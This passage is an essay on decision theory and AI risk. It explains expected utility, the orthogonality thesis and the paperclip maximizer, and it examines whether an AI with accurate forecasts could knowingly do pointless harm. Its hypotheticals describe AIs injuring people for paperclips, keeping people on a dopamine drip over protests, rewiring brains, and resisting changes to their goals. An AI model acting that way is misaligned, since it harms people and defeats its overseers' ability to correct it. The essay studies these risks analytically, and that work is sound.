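# Could an AI harm humanity while judging the harm pointless?

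## What do an AI's forecasts and its values each contribute to a decision?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, among actions whose results are uncertain. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one, usually a person, sometimes a firm, and in AI safety research a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents as standard the view that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values together completely determine what it chooses, though some philosophers dispute this.

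An AI could harm people because its beliefs are wrong. For example, it might recommend a lethal dose of a drug because it underestimates the drug's toxicity. Better information would prevent that kind of accident. A different worry is that an AI could foresee the harm correctly, see no point in it, and cause it anyway. Whether that is possible depends on what determines an AI's choices besides its forecasts.

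### Forecasts, utilities and rules

A forecast here is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the outcomes of each action it could take. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A decision rule turns forecasts and utilities into a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the standard theory into the same three parts and presents rival theories as attempts to replace or extend one of them.

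The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action and o is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, U(o) is the outcome's utility, and Σ stands for the sum of these products over all the outcomes. (Decision theorists disagree about whether P(o | a) should reflect only what the action causes or also what it is evidence for. In most everyday choices the two readings give the same answer.)

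The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella would yield 4 and leaving it would yield 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The walker should then leave it, although the chance of rain and the order of the walker's preferences are the same.

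A utility function has to express how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Decision theorists measure this by asking what risks the agent would accept. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she finds Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any of her choices. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and utilities are informative only when options are compared, so a utility of 0 does not mean "worthless".

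An agent's forecasts are accurate if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the events to which it assigns a 10% probability happen. Such an agent is often uncertain and sometimes surprised. Saying that a machine has "values" means that its utility function gives some outcomes higher numbers than others, and doesn't imply that the machine has feelings.

### Two AIs that agree about every fact

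Suppose two AIs run identical paperclip factories and each must choose between two plans. Both forecast, correctly and with certainty, that plan A will produce 1,000 paperclips and harm nobody, and that plan B will produce 1,200 and injure people living nearby. The single-minded AI values only paperclips. The harm-averse AI also values paperclips, but subtracts 10,000 from a plan's paperclip total if anyone gets hurt.

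| | Shared forecast | Utility for the single-minded AI | Utility for the harm-averse AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1,000 paperclips, no injuries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Plan B | 1,200 paperclips, injuries | 1,200 | −8,800 |

The single-minded AI picks plan B and the harm-averse AI picks plan A. They agree on the facts, so neither could correct the other with evidence. If an engineer showed the single-minded AI photographs of the injured, they would only confirm what it had already forecast. That AI is not hostile to anyone, because its utility function gives injuries no weight, positive or negative.

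When harm is uncertain, the harm-averse AI's choice depends heavily on its forecasts. If plan B injures people with probability p, its expected utility for this AI is 1,200 − 10,000p, which exceeds plan A's 1,000 whenever p is below 2%. At a 1% risk, plan B's expected utility is 1,100, so the AI picks it despite disliking injuries. With a penalty of 10,000, the AI accepts at most a 2% risk of injuring people in return for 200 extra paperclips. If the true risk were 30% but the AI estimated it at 1%, it would pick plan B and expose people to fifteen times the risk its own values allow. The value of p makes no difference to the single-minded AI's choice.

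Changing the decision rule can also change the outcome, even when forecasts and utilities stay the same. Möller and Marrone's university lecture slides on AI agents, *Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, contrast expected utility with a rule for agents that have no probabilities to work with, which is to choose the option with the best worst-case result. Under that rule, the harm-averse AI facing a 1% risk picks plan A, because the worst result of plan A is 1,000 and the worst result of plan B is −8,800. Expected utility favoured plan B.

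Changing the decision rule can also put the people nearby at greater risk. Some philosophers argue that an agent should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Suppose plan B carries a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe on which the AI places a penalty of 10 billion. An AI that maximizes expected utility scores plan B at 1,200 − 10,000 = −8,800 and rejects it. An AI that rounds one in a million down to zero scores it at 1,200 and goes ahead, despite the large penalty it places on the catastrophe.

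Why, then, do most writers start from expected utility? Much of the answer lies in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries and laid down four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, it likes C at least as much as A.
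- Continuity: a lottery that ranks between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the agent's preference between them.

Any agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks them can lose money. For example, an agent that would trade A for B and B for C, but prefers A to C, will also pay a little to trade C back for A. It then has A again but has lost the payment, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

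Critics question how the theory handles infinite or unbounded values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. But even accepting the whole theory doesn't commit someone to any view about what an agent should want. Its conditions govern only how preferences relate to one another, and the single-minded AI can satisfy them all. *Expected utility agent*, a short reference entry by Yudkowsky and alexei for AI safety researchers, gives selfishness, altruism and paperclips as examples of what the utilities might reflect.

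### The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip example, now standard in this field, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 article *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers had made a serious mistake in designing its goals, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose an arbitrary goal to show that an artificial mind need not share human motives. The machine in his story need not be malicious, or mistaken about what the factories will do to the people in their way.

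A final, or terminal, goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of plastic, which people make because it is useful and rarely because they value making it for its own sake. The same page describes a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't fear death, but it steps out of the way of a truck because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were crushed. If sacrificing itself were the best way to deliver the coffee, it would do that instead.

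In the paperclip story, making more paperclips is the final goal, and building factories is an instrumental one. New information can remove the reason for an instrumental goal without changing the final goal. If the paperclip maximizer becomes convinced that a factory will never produce anything, it has no further reason to build it. It would still make more paperclips even if it were convinced that the universe already held more than anyone could use, because its utility function doesn't measure whether paperclips are useful to anyone.

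If an AI harms people only as a means to a goal, it should lose its reason to harm them once it learns that the harm doesn't serve that goal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful, but limits this claim to what happens "in a well-functioning mind". An AI whose final goal includes the harm would not lose its reason in this way.

### Why a forecast alone moves nothing

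The best-known defender of the separation between belief and motive is the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reasoning by itself never produces an action. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and without some such purpose he wouldn't care about the total. A person can learn by reasoning what causes what, but this gives her no reason to act if she is indifferent to both the causes and the effects. This is why Hume called reason the "slave of the passions". By "passions" he meant desires and aversions of every kind, including calm ones such as benevolence.

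Hume thought a desire can be unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the agent chooses means that will not achieve the end. Someone who makes neither mistake could prefer the ruin of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without being unreasonable. Both mistakes are failures of forecasting. If Hume is right, an AI with accurate forecasts could therefore have almost any utility function without its desires being unreasonable.

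Hume also wrote that wanting to do something as a way of getting something else depends on believing that it works, and that a person who discovers it doesn't work becomes indifferent to doing it.

Philosophers now often describe the contrast as a difference in "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the shopping list and the detective's record both include butter but the man bought margarine instead, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. Michael Smith later tried to turn the metaphor of fit into a definition. On his account, a person who sees that something is not so tends to stop believing it, but a person who wants it to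 be so tends to keep wanting it and to act on that desire.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives two counterexamples to the definition. A man sees storm clouds and admits that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will stay dry. His belief persists despite how things look, just as a desire is supposed to. A fair-weather football fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. If Smith says that only evidence the person accepts should count, he is using belief to define belief, which is circular. This seems a good objection to direction of fit as a definition, but a weaker one to the distinction itself, since Sobel and Copp accept that beliefs and desires are subject to different standards. The problem does not arise for an agent built on the formula above, because P and U are separate functions and an engineer could rewrite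 one without changing the other.

Some philosophers pose a more serious challenge by denying that motivation always needs a separate desire. The PhilPapers survey page *desire and motivation* lists among them the "besire" theorists, whose name for the disputed state combines "belief" and "desire". If some beliefs motivate by themselves, an AI that came to believe that hurting people is wrong might acquire a motive to stop from that belief alone, and accurate beliefs would then constrain its values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) replies that Hume's view supports his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view.

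### The question

The rest of the argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the AI's forecasts are accurate, which excludes harm by miscalculation. The second is that its utility function stays fixed throughout the case under discussion, which excludes an AI that starts out benign and later comes to want something else. The second assumption is fairly natural for a maximizer with one clear goal. As Bostrom pointed out, an agent judges a proposed change of goal by its current goal, and a paperclip maximizer would expect fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

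The agent described here is an idealization. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every real goal-directed system, including humans, is at best a "pseudo-agent". How closely trained AI systems resemble the ideal is an empirical question. For an agent that does fit it, the question is whether its values, or the rule that combines them with its forecasts, can still lead it to do harm it judges pointless when its utility function is fixed and its forecasts are accurate.

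## When is it contradictory to say that an AI does harm it judges pointless?

People may call an act pointless because it gains nothing, gains something not worth having, is unlikely to succeed, or comes too late to help. On the strictest of these meanings, that the act gains nothing, the claim that an AI knowingly does pointless harm is very nearly self-contradictory.

### Harm that brings no gain

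Harm is strictly pointless for an AI if it brings no gain in the AI's own expected utility over the best harmless alternative. Suppose the paperclip factory also has a plan C, which would produce 900 paperclips and injure people nearby. For an AI that values only paperclips, these injuries are strictly pointless because plan A produces 1,000 paperclips and injures nobody. This is true even though plan C produces far more paperclips than leaving the factory idle. The injuries under plan B are not strictly pointless, because plan B produces 1,200 paperclips and no harmless plan produces as many.

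Let H be the harmful action and S the best harmless one. The gain from the harm is

G = EU(H) − EU(S)

and the harm is strictly pointless when G is zero or negative. A maximizer takes an action whose expected utility is at least as high as that of every other action available to it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use the same rule in a mathematical model of how a very capable AI with a badly specified goal could cause a disaster.

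If G is negative, S has a higher expected utility than H. Since S was available, an expected-utility maximizer would not have taken H. Saying that it did is contradictory, because it implies both that no available action had a higher expected utility than H and that S did.

If G is exactly zero, H and S tie, and the rule permits either one when no other action scores higher. It is then not contradictory to say that the AI does the harm, but nothing in its forecasts or utilities favours doing it.

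This argument doesn't depend on the AI caring about people, and it holds whether the harm is a scratched car or human extinction. The paperclip maximizer rejects plan C for the same reason it would reject a slow machine.

The contradiction is in the description of the AI and does not physically limit what a machine can do. The philosopher Johanna Thoma explains that defenders of expected utility theory regard maximizing as a requirement of rationality. A machine can fail to meet that requirement. If an AI carried out plan C while correctly forecasting that plan C would produce 900 paperclips and plan A would produce 1,000, engineers should conclude that it was not maximizing paperclips.

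Whether the claim is contradictory also depends on what preferences are. Some economists treat preferences as just choices, or dispositions to choose. On their view, an AI that harms people prefers to do so by definition, and no agent could act against its preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. An agent could then judge one action better but do another, and only the assumption that the AI maximizes rules this out.

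Häggström (2021) takes a view of machines closer to that of the economists in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Müller and Cannon had suggested that an intelligent machine might revise its goals on reflection and still not act on the revised goals. Häggström replies that this "contradicts the very meaning" of an AI's goals, which he takes to be whatever the AI acts to achieve.

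### What the proof assumes

The proof uses a single comparison of H and S as both the AI's judgement and the basis of its choice, which is valid only if the utility function stays fixed between the two. Suppose that on Monday an AI that values only paperclips judges plan C pointless. On Tuesday an engineer rewrites its utility function to also value copper wire, which plan C produces in quantity, and on Wednesday the AI carries out plan C. The AI has then done harm that it once judged pointless but no longer judged pointless when it acted.

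An AI that maximizes expected utility cannot choose an action to which it assigns a lower expected utility than another, even if its forecasts are badly mistaken. But mistaken forecasts can lead it to harm people pointlessly without knowing it. If it wrongly forecast that plan C would produce 1,100 paperclips, it would choose that plan, injure people and end up with 100 fewer paperclips than plan A would have produced. The assumption of accurate forecasts excludes such cases.

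An AI can have a reason to do harm even when the harm might not achieve its goal. For example, it could correctly give a harmful plan a 60% chance of success and choose it because even at those odds the plan scored higher than any harmless one. If the plan fails, people suffer and the AI gains nothing, but the harm was not strictly pointless when the AI chose it.

The proof also fails for agents that follow a different rule. An agent that accepts any plan producing at least 800 paperclips could settle on plan C even if it knew that plan A was better. An agent that chooses partly at random could do the same. Researchers often model imperfect decision-makers as "Boltzmann-rational", meaning they take better actions more often but give every action some probability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022)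 defines the probability of an action as proportional to exp(β × A), where A measures how good the action is compared with the best one and β controls how closely the agent approaches perfect maximizing.

Suppose such an agent has only two actions, and the harmful one scores one unit less than the harmless one. The agent takes the harmful action about 27% of the time when β is 1, and about once in 22,000 choices when β is 10. It does strictly pointless harm because its choices are partly random, not because of anything it values.

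### Ties

Suppose plan D produces exactly 1,000 paperclips, like plan A, but also injures people. The harm-averse AI subtracts 10,000 for the injuries, so it scores plan D at −9,000 and rejects it. The single-minded AI gives both plans the same score. Similarly, Häggström remarks that killing everyone has exactly zero utility, all else being equal, for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called what an agent does in such a case "picking" rather than "choosing". Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition, on which people choose when differences in their preferences determine which option they take. Someone who takes one sweet from a bowl of identical sweets has no preference among them, and so only picks. Leibniz had already written that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice".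 *The Concept of Picking* adds that an agent with no reasons left to decide between its options must rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons.

An AI could break ties with a line of code. Marklund and colleagues number all the possible probability distributions over outcomes in advance, and their model takes the lowest-numbered one among those tied, so whether anyone gets hurt in a tie depends on the order of the numbering. Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that give every optimal action some probability, and such an agent would sometimes carry out plan D.

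In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study a principal who delegates decisions to an agent and can pay it a bonus to influence them. They assume that the agent settles every tie in the principal's favour. They acknowledge that this makes their model less general, and the maximizing rule gives no reason to assume it.

A strict maximizer with accurate forecasts could therefore knowingly do strictly pointless harm in an exact tie. But an exact tie is easy to break. Suppose that injuring people under plan D uses electricity that would otherwise have made a hundredth of a paperclip. Plan D then scores 999.99, and the single-minded AI takes plan A. More generally, if the two actions would tie except that doing the harm lowers expected utility by c, then EU(H) = EU(S) − c, which is below EU(S) however small c is. The loss must be in the AI's own utility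 function. Using time or energy, or risking that people fight back, could each cause such a loss by reducing the number of paperclips.

An example from Ben-Porat and colleagues shows that a small bonus can change an agent's choice. The agent's favourite course of action is worth 8 to it, and another that suits the principal better is worth 7. A bonus of 1 for the second makes them equal, and with any larger bonus the agent would choose the second without an assumption about how it breaks ties. They also point out that two almost identical ways of allocating the bonus can have arbitrarily different results for the principal. Similarly, whether the people living near the factory get hurt depends on a hundredth of a paperclip.

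A small loss from *avoiding* the harm has the opposite effect. If plan A needed a filter to protect the neighbours, and fitting it meant making a hundredth of a paperclip less, the single-minded AI would take plan D. The AI would gain by the harm, so the harm would no longer be strictly pointless, though hardly anyone would think the gain worth an injury. An AI's indifference to people therefore gives them little protection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system optimizing some variables will often push the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that this is not obviously true, and finds it likely mainly where the optimization drives the system's own target to unusual values. A machine that makes as many paperclips as it can would do that, so the objection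 gives little reassurance here.

Someone who watched an AI carry out plan D could not tell from this alone whether it wanted the injuries or had merely picked between plans it rated equally. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a study of how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, notes that different reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy.

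Ties are also easy to confuse with cases in which the agent has no view about which option is better. *Randomization vs. Selection* calls the first "indifference" and the second "noncomparability". It shows that an agent that repeatedly chooses at random between noncomparable options can lose money, whereas one that does so between equally good options loses nothing. Making one of two noncomparable options slightly better or worse doesn't necessarily give the agent a preference between them. For example, a student who can't rank a career in law against one in music will probably still be unable to after someone offers her ten dollars to study law. The proof doesn't cover an AI with gaps like this in its preferences, because no single utility function describes those preferences.

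### Why "it values its goal highly" explains nothing

A tempting reply to the proof is that an AI might do the harm anyway because it assigns an enormous value to its goal. But, as mentioned earlier, the scale of a maximizer's utilities doesn't affect its choices. If an engineer multiplies every utility by a positive number k and then adds a constant c, the expected utility of an action a becomes

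EU′(a) = Σ P(o | a) × (k × U(o) + c) = k × EU(a) + c

because the probabilities add up to 1. The constant cancels when the AI compares two actions, so the gain from the harm changes from G to k × G. If k is a million, the gain from choosing plan C over plan A goes from −100 to −100 million, and the gain from choosing plan D stays at zero. The AI now values paperclips a million times as much, on paper, and makes all the same choices.

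Ratios between differences in utility do affect choices. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that assigns 0 to having no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. The agent can have vanilla for certain, or gamble on getting chocolate and risk getting nothing. A 50% chance of chocolate is worth 4, so it takes the vanilla. A 70% chance is worth 5.6, so it gambles. It switches at the probability

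p = (U(vanilla) − U(nothing)) / (U(chocolate) − U(nothing)) = 5/8 = 62.5%

Multiplying the utilities by a million gives 5,000,000/8,000,000, which is still 62.5%. Adding 5 to each gives (10 − 5)/(13 − 5), also 62.5%. But if only the utility of chocolate is raised, from 8 to 500, the agent will give up its vanilla for any chance of chocolate above 1%. Skalse and colleagues note that rescaling by a positive number and adding a constant are the only changes to a utility function that preserve every preference between lotteries.

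So an AI can value something highly only relative to other things it values. Arbital points out that anyone who claims to assign one gain a utility of 1,000,000 and another a utility of 1 must want the first a million times as much. Such an agent would give up a guaranteed smaller gain for any chance above one in a million of the larger one. A ratio that extreme could make a harmful act worthwhile to the agent even if the act had little chance of securing the larger gain, but only by making G positive, and then the harm isn't strictly pointless.

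Without further assumptions, it also makes no sense to say that an AI values paperclips more than people value their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two people can rank every option and every lottery identically even if the options range from hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other. Their utility functions don't show the difference. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions one assumption that would give the numbers more meaning, namely that some option deserves a utility of zero. An analyst who could defend that assumption could say that the AI values one option twice as much as another, but still could not compare the AI's values with anyone else's.

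For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the scale of the utilities does affect behaviour. Multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, and makes strictly pointless harm less likely. In the earlier example, the chance of such harm falls from 27% to about 1 in 22,000.

### Other meanings of "pointless"

Writers on AI also use "pointless" more loosely. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, for example, mentions "how pointless it is to pursue paperclips" while arguing that a highly intelligent machine could pursue them without any defect in its reasoning. The pursuit is pointless there only by human standards. The table lists this meaning and five others under which an AI could do pointless harm.

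| What "pointless" means | Example |
|---|---|
| Worthless by human or moral standards | An AI injures people to make 200 more paperclips than anyone could use. |
| Not wanted for its own sake | An AI demolishes a village, to which it is indifferent, because it needs the iron ore underneath. |
| Almost certain to achieve nothing | An AI poisons a reservoir for a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome to which it assigns an enormous utility. |
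| Of use only in an event the AI does not expect | An AI whose utility function counts only outcomes in which a dam bursts tears down homes to build a flood wall, although it forecasts that the dam will hold. |
| Useless now but required by a policy | An AI with a policy of cutting off a town's electricity after any theft from its factory does so after a theft, although this recovers nothing. |
| Called useless by a part of the system that does not control action | An AI writes that deleting a hospital's records would achieve nothing, and the part of the program that selects its actions deletes them. |

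In the cases of the paperclips, the iron ore, the long shot and the flood wall, the AI's action raises its own expected utility, so G is positive and the proof doesn't apply. For the AI that cuts off the electricity, G may be negative at the moment it acts, because it compared whole policies in advance rather than single actions. In the AI that deletes the records, the part that judges the harm and the part that selects the action may have different utility functions, but the proof assumes they share one.

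## Could an AI see that its goal is worthless and pursue it anyway?

An AI could injure people to make paperclips nobody will ever use without contradicting itself, because doing so increases its utility by its own utility function. Many people find this hard to believe because they expect an AI clever enough to overpower humanity to notice that surplus paperclips are worthless and stop making them. It would stop only if noticing this gave it a reason to.

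### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He pictures the two as perpendicular axes of a graph, where each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not skill at choosing worthwhile ends. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

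Some philosophers think that certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom is willing to grant that this man is irrational, but says he could still be superb at prediction and planning. Similarly, it may be irrational to want useless paperclips, but that doesn't show that a machine with that goal would be bad at making them.

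Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any goal that an agent could feasibly work towards, there could be an agent that pursues it. This excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. In the strong form, such an agent also needs no special flaw or complication, and pursuing the goal is no harder for it than working out how to achieve the goal.

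The argument for the strong form starts with a thought experiment in which rich aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would remember to eat, and they would do whatever research helped production, without coming to believe that paperclips mattered in themselves. An AI that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same practical questions. If it could go on wanting them only by failing to realize how pointless they are, that failure might make it less capable than the paid humans, in which case the strong form would be false.

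Arbital argues that an AI could pursue paperclips while knowing that humans consider them worthless. How many paperclips a plan will produce and whether humans consider them worthless are both questions of fact, and the AI can answer both correctly. Human opinion matters to the AI only if it affects production, for instance because people who object might try to switch the AI off.

The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximizer. Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. Some designs also can't take every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent described on Arbital, can value only functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis to draw the modest conclusion that training an AI to be very good at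 means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will value human welfare or be averse to power.

### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, argued in 2013 that a superintelligence could understand what people meant and still not act on it. He was answering the common suggestion that programmers could simply tell it to do what they mean, since it would be able to work that out. His phrase for the problem was "the genie knows, but doesn't care". In his example, someone asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil her values and gets a disaster, even though the genie understands her wish better than she does. The disaster happens because the genie's utility function doesn't refer to what she meant, not because the genie is stupid, weak or hostile.

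Programmers have to give the system its first goal before it is superintelligent, when they don't fully understand what they want it to value. If they get the goal wrong, the smarter system can later work out exactly what they should have written, but knowing this improves its forecasts without changing its utility function. The programmers can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write the code it will grow from. They could instruct the early system to adopt good values as soon as it understands them, but they would first have to specify what counts as good values, and the later system would inherit any mistake in that specification.

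The argument came under new scrutiny after OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits fairly well. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an online essay, discusses whether Bensinger and his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares should now think it easier to give an AI good values. Its author denies claiming that MIRI expected AIs not to understand human values. The dispute is largely about how to specify those values. If a language model contains a usable approximation of them, programmers can point an AI at something they lacked in 2013. Others reply that making an AI care about that approximation is a separate problem, and the essay's defenders accept the distinction.

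Another criticism is that Bensinger's argument assumes programmers write the utility function by hand, which nobody does for a language model. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point that it takes an argument to show that a superintelligence would understand morality or instructions so poorly that programmers would have to give it goals this crudely. These criticisms weaken the case that disaster is likely, but they don't show that an agent that knows what people want must want it too.

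### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore rejected the possibility that an AI could see that its goal is worthless and pursue it anyway. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses an AI whose programmers tell it to maximize human happiness. The AI decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, and carries on when people protest. MIRI had published a similar story in which a superintelligence rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

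Loosemore's argument starts from the fact that any real reasoning system makes mistakes, and that a superintelligence would know this about itself. Its concepts fit the world imperfectly, its probabilities may be wrong, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell it that the drip plan conflicts with their intentions and must come from a design error, and it understands the overwhelming evidence that they are right. If it goes ahead anyway, Loosemore argues, it must be treating its own conclusions as beyond question, a rule he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". It would be acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it is not. He thinks no coherent system could tolerate this contradiction, least of all a superintelligent one.

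In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore also asks how such an AI could have become superintelligent, since an AI that ignores a gigantic inconsistency in the case of the drip has probably ignored others throughout its development. He expects an AI with this flaw to notice it and redesign itself to work more like a human brain, in which many weak constraints together determine what to do. He insists that his objection is to the AI's logic and doesn't assume that the AI shares human morality.

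In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion in which Loosemore took part, readers mainly replied that the AI need not think itself infallible. It can listen to the programmers and agree that they never wanted the drip and now regard its goal as a mistake. It has found a conflict between its plan and its makers' intentions, but it would be incoherent only if it found a conflict between the plan and its own utility function.

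Suppose a literal nanny AI has a utility function that measures only dopamine, and scores the drip plan at 100 and leaving people alone at 40. At first the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that its programmers don't want the drip. They protest, and it correctly raises this to 99%. Neither score changes, because the function doesn't measure the programmers' wishes. If the programmers had shown instead that the drip would fail to raise dopamine, the plan's score would have fallen. Telling the AI that its plan results from an error therefore gives it a reason to stop if the error is in its forecasts, but not if the error is in the utility function they gave it.

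Loosemore responded in the discussion that the AI has massive evidence that its action is inconsistent with the goal statement meant to justify it, and that it knows the literal reading is wrong but acts on it anyway. One participant objected that this was a new accusation, because acting on a conclusion you believe is different from being compelled to act on one you know is mistaken. Loosemore said he had meant something close to the second all along.

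The disagreement is about what the AI's goal is. Loosemore is right that the AI should correct itself if its goal is to do what the English words "make humans happy" mean, because it has misread them. But if the goal is a piece of code that scores brain chemistry, those words are only the programmers' description of the code, and the AI hasn't misread anything. A participant in the discussion gave the example of an AI that must make human brain chemistry resemble a state extracted from its training data. This AI would learn nothing about brain chemistry from arguments about true happiness or human rights.

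Loosemore's argument about development is harder to dismiss, because an AI that constantly did absurd things would learn little. But the literal nanny looks absurd only where its goal and its makers' intentions call for different actions. While it has little power, the best ways to raise people's dopamine may be to entertain them and treat their illnesses, and it could learn a great deal about the world by doing so. Yudkowsky had made the same point about an AI that learns to value smiling faces. It would appear to work well during development, and would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles only after it had become very powerful.

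### AIs that follow their makers' intentions

Loosemore's objection does apply to an AI whose utility function refers to what its programmers intend. Suppose a deferential nanny AI gives the drip plan +100 if the programmers want it and −1,000 if they don't, and gives 0 to doing nothing. If it sees a 5% chance that they don't want the drip, the plan scores 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so the AI favours it. After the protest raises that chance to 99%, the plan scores 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −989. If the AI understood the protest and went ahead anyway, it would not be maximizing that utility function.

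Building such an AI requires code that actually refers to the programmers' intentions. Loosemore proposes "checking code" that compares every plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but he also warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore found this odd, because an AI that must ask before it acts should ask the programmers before altering their brains. He concluded that Yudkowsky had assumed an AI that puts efficiency above everything else, which no designer has to build.

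Both have a point, because they describe different designs. Code that checks actions and blocks every unapproved one would also block the rewiring. An AI that scores plans by how satisfied the programmers end up has a reason to produce satisfaction by any means, including rewiring. Engineers can measure approval far more easily than they can write code that refers to intentions, so they could build the second design believing it was the first.

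A deferential AI could also defer to too few people. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gives the example of an AI that does whatever its programmers say will make humans happy. Someone might convince this AI that it had misunderstood its programmers, but not that it should listen to the rest of humanity. If the programmers sincerely wanted everyone on a drip, the AI could recognize that everyone else thought the project worthless and still carry it out.

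### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They doubt that it holds for general intelligence, because humans can reflect on their goals and a greater intellect should be able to as well.

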